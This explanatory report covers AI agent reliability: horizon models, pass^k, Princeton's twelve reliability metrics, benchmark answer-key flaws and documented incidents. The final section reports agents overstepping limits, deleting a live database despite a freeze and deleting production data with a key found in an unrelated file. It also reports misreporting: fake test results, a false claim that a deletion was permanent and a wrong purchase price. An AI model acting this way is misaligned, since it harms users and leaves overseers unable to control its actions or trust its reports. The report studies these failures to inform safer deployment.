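An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes 10-hour tasks 50% of the time, 20-hour tasks 25% of the time and 30-hour tasks 12.5% of the time. The longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate q lasts T₅₀ × log₂(1/q), where T₅₀ is the agent's horizon.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task for a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
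| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 91 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 9 minutes |

The model is the time-based version of pⁿ, and the same objections apply. Agents can repair errors, and some parts of a task are riskier than others. Ord presented it as a tentative fit to METR's early data. If it holds, each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of about ten, and an agent with a 10-hour horizon is dependable only on very short tasks.

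Later estimates do not fit the assumption of a constant failure rate well. For three AI models, METR's published 80% horizons are much shorter than this assumption would imply.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon METR estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | About 25 minutes |
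| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, before METR corrected an error in its method and lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. The correction is too small to explain the difference, but the 80% horizons are weak evidence. METR (2026) cautions that the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from a fitted curve with only two parameters. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the curve can become flatter and the agent's 80% horizon can fall, even though it is no worse on short tasks.

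The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian is a better test because it does not assume the data have that shape. If an agent with a 30-minute horizon had a constant failure rate, it would complete about 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no change in difficulty between these task lengths.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The failure rate could still be constant within each kind of task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is then about 4.9 hours. A single constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 95 minutes, but the true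 figure is about 43 minutes because the agent has failed many of the difficult tasks by then.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about nine seconds. Both are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are alike. But a deployer that needs 99% reliability cannot derive a safe task length from a published horizon and has to test the agent on the tasks it will be used for.

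### Can the agent do it again?

Two measures help distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks, such as foreign-currency invoices, from one that fails at random. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. OpenAI researchers popularised it in 2021 for code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits an agent that deals with customers or moves money, since each attempt has real effects.

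Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves six and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.6. Both have an average success rate of 60%, but their results differ greatly over five attempts at each task.

| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 8% | 99% |

Agent B's chance of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. B is therefore better suited to work that allows retries, and A to work where the first result counts. Reporting only pass@5 would make B look almost perfect and hide that it fails two attempts in five.

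Testers don't know an agent's true success probability, so they must estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The tester then averages the estimates over all the tasks. With four successes in six runs, for example, C(4,3) = 4 of the C(6,3) = 20 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20%. Cubing the observed success rate of 4/6 would give 30%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). In this example, the estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two of the six runs failed and any group of three must therefore include a success.

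Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written company policy and uses tools to read and change a database. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the state it should be in, so an agent gets no credit for telling the customer that it has changed the flight if it hasn't. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 60% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

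Repeated success is only one part of reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues include it in a profile of twelve metrics.

### Why computer-use agents fail on tasks they can do

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, investigated what makes an agent inconsistent. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks and never solved the remaining fifth or so.

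The researchers tested three possible causes, mostly with three runs per task. One was randomness, since models normally choose each piece of text partly by chance. Removing this randomness raised pass^3 for two small models, from 12.5% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it for a third, Qwen, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Without random choices, agents still failed on some runs of tasks they had solved on others. Cosmetic changes to the screen also affected results, lowering pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

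Unclear instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote each instruction to state exactly what the benchmark would accept, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. It reached 63.2% when a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and let the agent try again, up to five times. Telling the agent only that it had failed, with the same number of retries, gave 55.7%. Kimi 2.5 gained the most from explanations, rising from 35.7% to 63.4%.

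The last possible cause was that agents choose a different plan on each run. The researchers extracted lessons from earlier attempts and gave them to the agent as a plan for later ones. After two rounds, this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% in the first round, then rose to 66.2% in the second. The researchers suspected that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects were hard to see in the screen recordings used to extract the lessons.

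Some of these gains would be hard to reproduce at work because the clarified instructions and the simulated user both drew on the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user may not know exactly what they want until they see the result. Still, vague instructions accounted for a sizeable part of the inconsistency, which is a good reason for an agent to ask about an ambiguous task before acting on it.

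The averages also show that many of these agents' failures were concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 57.6% of attempts with the original instructions. If every task had been equally difficult, its pass^3, the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts, would have been 0.576³, or 19%, but it was 45.4%.

### What happens when the right action is to stop?

Agents can also fail consistently because they carry on when they should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) tests this with 97 data-analysis tasks drawn from 15 industrial quality-control cases. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, a standard sequence for improving a factory process. Engineers following it must check at each stage that the next one makes sense. For example, if a measuring gauge causes too much of the variation in the data, they must fix the gauge before analysing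 anything else.

The researchers created two versions of each check that were identical except for the result. In one, the data passed and the agent should continue. In the other, the data failed and the agent should stop or take another route. An agent therefore could not do well by always continuing or always stopping. Thirteen models from six providers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, attempted every task three times.

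At the matched checks, the agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued but only 19% of the time when they should not have. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly calculated and reported the failed check, then ran the analysis that the check ruled out. Depending on the model, the agents solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 10% to 29% on all three attempts (pass^3). Running the agents again, or letting them vote, would seldom have helped, because they usually made the same mistake.

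Peng and colleagues scored strictly, counting any forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. They also asked certified quality experts to judge a sample of the reports from 11 agents without knowing which agent wrote them. By the experts' standard, the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the checks where the agent should have stopped, with a confidence interval of 31% to 61%. This failure rate is much lower than the automatic score suggests, but it would still be serious in a factory.

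Telling the agents that they could stop early helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% at checks where it should stop, but fell from 82% to 67% at checks where it should continue. The other 12 models stayed below 50% at the checks where they should stop. This instruction may therefore replace failures to stop with unnecessary stops, and a deployer has to test for both.

### How many runs are enough?

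A small number of runs can reveal large problems but cannot show that an agent is highly reliable. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of passing three attempts in a row. An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as low as 74%. Three or ten runs per task are useful for comparing agents over a whole benchmark, where results are combined across tasks, but give little information about any one task.

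Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the same calculation as for the payment approvals (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tester needs about 4,700 runs in total if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail. For comparison, METR does about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have similar results, so they are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian built this correlation into their preferred model. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks 30 times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.2. A standard correction divides the 3,000 runs by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, so they provide about as much information as 440 independent runs. If no runs failed, the tester could claim a failure rate below about 7 in 1,000, instead of below 1 in 1,000. The tester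 would learn more by running 3,000 different tasks once each, but writing and checking that many tasks takes far more work than repeating a few.

### When the answer key is wrong

More runs do not help if the benchmark marks correct work as wrong. Researchers who rechecked τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. If all 24 tasks rejected the right outcome, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. Benchmarks can also inflate scores by marking wrong work as correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) showed that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks. In those tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

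Faulty keys also distort measures of consistency. When a key rejects the right answer, a dependable agent fails on every attempt, so it appears unable to do the task, like agent A on four of its tasks. If the instructions allow several reasonable results and the key accepts only one, a competent agent can look as erratic as agent B. The gains from clearer instructions on OSWorld suggest that this happens often.

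Benchmark designers can catch many of these errors. Peng and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution received full marks on every task and that an agent that did nothing received none. They also had experts review a sample of the answer key, which labels whether the agent should stop or continue. The experts agreed with 39 of 40 "stop" labels but only 16 of 20 "continue" labels, and the researchers left the disputed labels unchanged. METR uses software to flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the grading system instead of doing the task, and several people then review them.

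Some disagreement about the right answer usually remains, which limits how much reliability a benchmark can demonstrate. If 2% of the answer keys wrongly reject correct work, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, and extra runs cannot show that it meets a 99% requirement.

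## What does reliability include beyond the success rate, and how do agents score?

An agent can pass the same test every time and still fail when a customer words a request differently, report full confidence in a wrong answer, or refund the wrong person. To measure such failures, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve reliability metrics and applied them to 15 AI models. They found that over about two years the models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, though that conclusion depends heavily on how they built the metrics.

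### What the team took from engineering

Measuring reliability in the engineering sense that NIST uses requires a clear definition of failure, a forecast of the demands on the system and a fixed range of operating conditions. All three are uncertain for an agent that browses the web, because it may reach the right result by an unsafe route, its users can ask for almost anything, and the websites it depends on keep changing.

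Rabanser and colleagues therefore did not try to estimate a single probability of failure. They looked at what safety standards in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and similar industries require, and found four recurring concerns:

- **Consistency** is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. Flight-critical software, for example, has to execute in the same way every time.
- **Robustness** is stable performance when conditions change. Aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
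- **Predictability** means that people can anticipate failures. Nuclear risk analysts model thousands of ways in which a reactor can fail, and many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty is too high.
- **Safety** means that failures have limited consequences. US aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

"Safety" is narrower here than in most writing about AI. It covers the harm an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task. It excludes deliberate attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in an invoice, and the question of whether the agent has the right goals. The team also left out uptime and ease of repair because these depend mainly on the servers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the same four dimensions but adds recoverability and governability for systems that have memory or act on the outside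 world.

### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

#### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times, calculates the share of successes p, and averages this formula over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A from the previous section, whose result on a given task never varies, scores 1. Agent B, which has a 60% chance of success on every task, scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

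These scores assume an unlimited number of runs. With five runs per task, agent B would sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by chance, and its average score would be about 0.23. Published scores based on five runs therefore tend to make erratic agents look more consistent than they are.

An agent that keeps changing how it does a task is harder to audit, even if the result is right. Two metrics compare an agent's trajectories across runs. One measures whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The other measures whether the actions come in the same order. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If a coding agent searches, reads, edits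 and tests on one run, but searches, edits, reads and tests on the next, it scores 1 for its mix of actions but only 0.5 for their order.

The last consistency metric measures how much an agent's use of resources such as time, money and tool calls varies between runs of the same task. The tester divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages these ratios, and calculates e to the power of minus that average. An agent with an average ratio of 0.5 scores about 0.61. A company would struggle to budget for an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

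#### Robustness

The three robustness metrics share a formula:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

The changed conditions are faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions. If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the agent scores 0.75. An agent that falls from 20% to 15% gets the same score, because the score is a ratio meant to separate robustness from capability.

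#### Predictability

All three predictability metrics use the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. To measure calibration, the tester groups tasks by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate − average confidence|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. A coding agent that reports 90% confidence whenever it flags a bug but is right only 55% of the time would have a calibration score of 0.65.

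Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a deployer decide which results to check.

The Brier score combines both qualities. For each task, the tester takes the difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

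Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that reports 50% confidence every time would score 0.75, whatever its accuracy. Any agent that scores below 0.75 would therefore do better by always reporting 50%.

#### Safety

Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The harm metric covers only the tasks on which it does break one. Each of these tasks gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The combined score follows the classic definition of risk as probability times severity:

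safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that does catastrophic harm on 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would usually raise its overall score. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

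The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99, so a deployer needs to know the frequency and severity of violations separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses much the same metrics but rejects any composite score and has testers set a minimum result for each metric before the runs begin.

### How the team tested 15 models

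The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, were released in early 2024. The newest, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were released in April and May 2026.

The team used questions from two benchmarks, 165 from GAIA (General AI Assistants) and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after other researchers had identified the faulty ones. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right, but the questions take several steps, such as finding a figure on a website and combining it with data from a spreadsheet. Each question has a short factual answer, so software can check responses against the key.

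Those faulty tasks had distorted predictability scores as well as success rates. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key marks it wrong. On the original τ-bench airline set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability score of 0.56, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. On the 26 verified tasks, its accuracy was 71.8% and its predictability score was 0.78.

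GAIA had problems too. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, says that agents could find the answers in a stored file or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to these sources before the final tests. They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where they could, the researchers turned off the random element in how a model chooses its words. They then changed the conditions:

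- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried typing. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- Software renamed data fields and altered formats, for example by changing 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
- Each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, usually a timeout or a server error.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules and harmful errors.

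### What the scores show

The table gives the dashboard's averages across both benchmarks for five of the models. In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed only the original 15 models.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
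| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Across all 15 models, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

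The two scales are hard to compare, however, because even the weakest model has an overall reliability of 0.69. It is fairer to compare how far each model falls short of a perfect score. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell by more than half, from 47% to 20%, while the shortfall in overall reliability fell by 44%, from 0.27 to 0.15. Reliability therefore lagged behind accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. Most of the gain in reliability came from predictability and robustness. The shortfall in consistency shrank only from 0.27 to 0.23.

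#### Consistency stayed weak

Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Scores in an early version of the paper were lower because the formula mistakenly gave zero to any task whose five runs didn't all have the same result. The team corrected the formula after four outside readers spotted the mistake.

Consistency also depended on the kind of task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.84 on τ-bench, where a few tools and a written policy limit what an agent can do, but 0.61 on GAIA.

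Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.73 for consistency, although Pro was more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that weak models fail consistently. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate model solved 12.9% of the questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79.2%, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. High consistency is therefore desirable only if the agent is also accurate.

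All the models scored higher for using the same mix of actions across runs than for using them in the same order. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to unstable planning. Part of the gap comes from the formulas, though. Two runs with the same actions in the same order must also have the same mix, so the order score can never exceed the mix score.

#### Wording mattered more than faults

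Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions had a larger and more variable effect, especially on GAIA. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 there, losing almost a third of its successes, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. A small misreading on GAIA can send the agent on a different web search, whereas a reworded request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions.

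The high scores for tool faults are less impressive than they look because the testing software retries failed calls. In the researchers' published pseudocode, it retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A simulated fault becomes a lasting failure only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or on about 2% of all calls. The test therefore gives little information about how an agent would cope with a service that is down for hours, as Z's was in Alice's case.

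The rewording test is also flawed because a paraphrase can add hints that make the task easier, which could hide some sensitivity to wording. One example paraphrase mentions France and Paris, which the original question left the agent to work out from the location of the Eiffel Tower. Few other researchers have examined the problem in connection with safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no benchmark whose main purpose was to test robustness.

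#### Agents learned how often they fail, but not when

Recent models estimate their average success rate much more accurately than earlier ones. Calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude models were generally the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently underestimated its success rate on GAIA.

Yet discrimination on GAIA fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between the same two Gemini models. The newer one answers far more questions correctly, but its confidence is little help in identifying the wrong answers. A deployer that used that confidence to decide which cases to send to a clerk would miss many of the failures. Nine of the 15 models averaged below 0.75 on the combined measure, so they would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence every time.

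#### Fewer violations, but some serious ones

The most recent models broke the rules less often. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

GPT-5.5's combined safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench can obscure how often the model broke rules. The dashboard's figures imply that it broke a rule on about 7% of the tasks, with an average severity of about 0.6, which is between medium and high. At that rate, an airline handling 10,000 similar requests a day would have about 700 violations.

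### Would a capable enough agent need separate reliability tests?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make an agent reliable, because an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. They consider this argument for focusing only on accuracy irrelevant to current agents, which are not perfect. They expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so that perfect scores remain out of reach.

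The formulas make the objection stronger than that reply suggests. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts, its true outcome consistency must be at least 0.64, and at 99% it must be at least 0.96, because there are too few failures for the results to vary much. The Brier score also rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time.

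The dashboard's results fit this pattern. Across the 15 models, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Predictability, as the team measured it, is therefore closely tied to capability. An independent review of the early version on PREreview, an open peer review platform, praised the work but called for an analysis of whether the metrics overlap. These correlations suggest that the metrics also overlap with accuracy.

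Even so, accuracy does not determine reliability. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 52.8% and an overall reliability of 0.73, while another model had a similar accuracy of 50.3% but a reliability of 0.80. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm failures do. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, agents typically have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the early version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach that level, but acknowledged that they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They expected progress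 to slow, though, because they thought going from 99% to 99.9% would be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### When is variety better than consistency?

A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. An agent that can try several routes may also cope better with an unexpected obstacle than one that always follows the same plan. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the metrics' weights or leave out metrics that do not suit the job.

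This is reasonable for trajectories. A company that pays invoices may not care whether its agent opens the contract or the invoice first, as long as it pays the right amount every time. But flexible weights let a seller choose the combination that makes its product look best. PREreview's reviewer wanted guidance on choosing weights, since a bank and a research team would have different priorities. Setting separate minimum scores before testing, as the financial services profile does, prevents most of this manipulation.

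### How far do the results apply beyond this experiment?

GAIA and τ-bench cover only a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench results come from only 26 airline tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 130 attempts, and one task that an agent always fails lowers its accuracy by almost four percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% on τ-bench and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.8%, a difference of about two attempts. The broad pattern across 15 models is more trustworthy than the ranking of any two.

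The team also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and scaffolds can make a large difference. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists a system from the Chinese company ZTE that scored 87% on GAIA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a model of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself scored 52.5% in the Princeton test. The comparison is rough because the tests may have used different questions and safeguards against looking up the answers. But it shows that a deployer cannot assume that a model will be equally reliable in another company's product. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

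The tests also turned off the random element in the models' output, which probably made the agents look better than they are by removing one source of inconsistency. Some agents need that randomness to reach their best accuracy, so they may be less consistent in normal use than their scores suggest.

Newer models have since overtaken those in the study. Two benchmarks published in November 2026 include some of them, although neither uses the twelve metrics. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks based on patterns in real, anonymised AI interactions. The tasks have short instructions and realistic clutter, such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, an AI agent. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that agents running on the leading models failed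 to fully complete about four in ten tasks. According to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first among 12 models. It also reported that 15.7% of the 53,100 runs involved a safety failure. This rate is higher than GPT-5.5's violation rate on τ-bench, but the tests use different tasks and rules, so the difference does not mean that agents have become less safe.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google team arranged 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of the groups. Randomly scattered errors would produce a similar drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time has about an 89% chance of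 answering four questions correctly (0.97⁴). This suggests that the mistakes were spread over many groups rather than confined to a few hard ones. The study tested models answering questions, not agents using tools, but it supports the Princeton finding that high accuracy can coexist with noticeable inconsistency.

### Can an AI model judge how safe an agent is?

On τ-bench, software can check whether an agent changed the right booking, but it cannot easily judge how much harm a mistake would do. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge harm, though it is older and weaker than most of the models it assessed. PREreview's reviewer pointed out that someone then has to show that the judge itself is reliable. The team lists the AI judge as a limitation and wants to develop safety metrics that people have validated.

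People could disagree about the weights even if the judge were perfect. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, under instructions that placed the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, labeled high severity. The researchers then converted scores from 5.5 to 8 into "medium", with a weight of 0.5. An agent that exposes one customer's data therefore gets half the penalty of an agent that deletes a database, though a hospital might reasonably consider the exposure worse.

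A related concern is that the agents rated their own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because customers of commercial models usually cannot see the internal probabilities that would allow a better estimate. Training a separate program to predict failures would require labelled examples for each model. But the agents gave their ratings only after finishing the task, so even a perfectly calibrated warning would come after the agent had issued the refund.

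## What goes wrong in real use, and do the people in charge catch it?

In ordinary use, agents have deleted companies' databases and spent people's money, and the people supervising them usually found out afterwards. The best data come from software development, where damage this serious appears to be rare. But when people approve an agent's commands individually, they seem to miss most of the dangerous ones.

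### Three well-documented failures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build apps by describing them. He spent nine days having it build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told the agent to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent produced fake test results and wrongly claimed that the deletion was permanent. Lemkin seems to have believed this claim, although The Stack found a rollback feature in Replit's documentation.

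The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had full access to the live data. Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project. Replit recovered the database, but Lemkin lost time and had a bad scare. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that Replit refunded him and promised to separate its agent from live systems.

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a smaller loss. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to his grocery accounts, forgetting that they held his card details. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees and a tip, and Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator reported it only afterwards, and gave the price as $19.68.

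OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The company admitted that this safeguard had failed and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Fowler paid for the eggs. The agent could not have bought anything if he had removed his saved cards first.

The third case did much more damage. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It sent the command using a digital key for Railway that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion, which took nine seconds,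 also erased the backups. It caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and some rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. But the key allowed the agent to delete live data, the backups were stored too close to the original data, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion commands from other software took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the delay to those commands, and Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company had recovered all the data. The outage harmed PocketOS and its customers.

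Like Alice's instruction to ask first, Lemkin's freeze, OpenAI's confirmation rule and Crane's configuration worked only if the model followed them. Nobody stopped any of the three actions in time. Lemkin and Crane got their data back because the platforms could restore it.

### What incident reports cannot show

Cases like these show what can go wrong and which safeguards were missing, but not how often failures happen. Ten deleted databases would be an alarming number in 10,000 agent sessions but a very low one in 10 million. Incident reports don't include the total number of sessions, because nobody reports the ones that went well.

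Incident counts also miss many failures. Lemkin, Fowler and Crane all noticed the problem and had an audience to tell. A failure goes uncounted if a company quietly restores a backup or never notices that an agent has altered some records. Press coverage also depends on how good the story is. The AI Incident Database lists five reports on the Replit deletion and one on Fowler's eggs.

Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that the proportion of projects with signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025. If the number of incidents had also doubled, the risk per project would be about the same. Individual entries can also be unreliable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data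 loss", although Railway has recovered the database.

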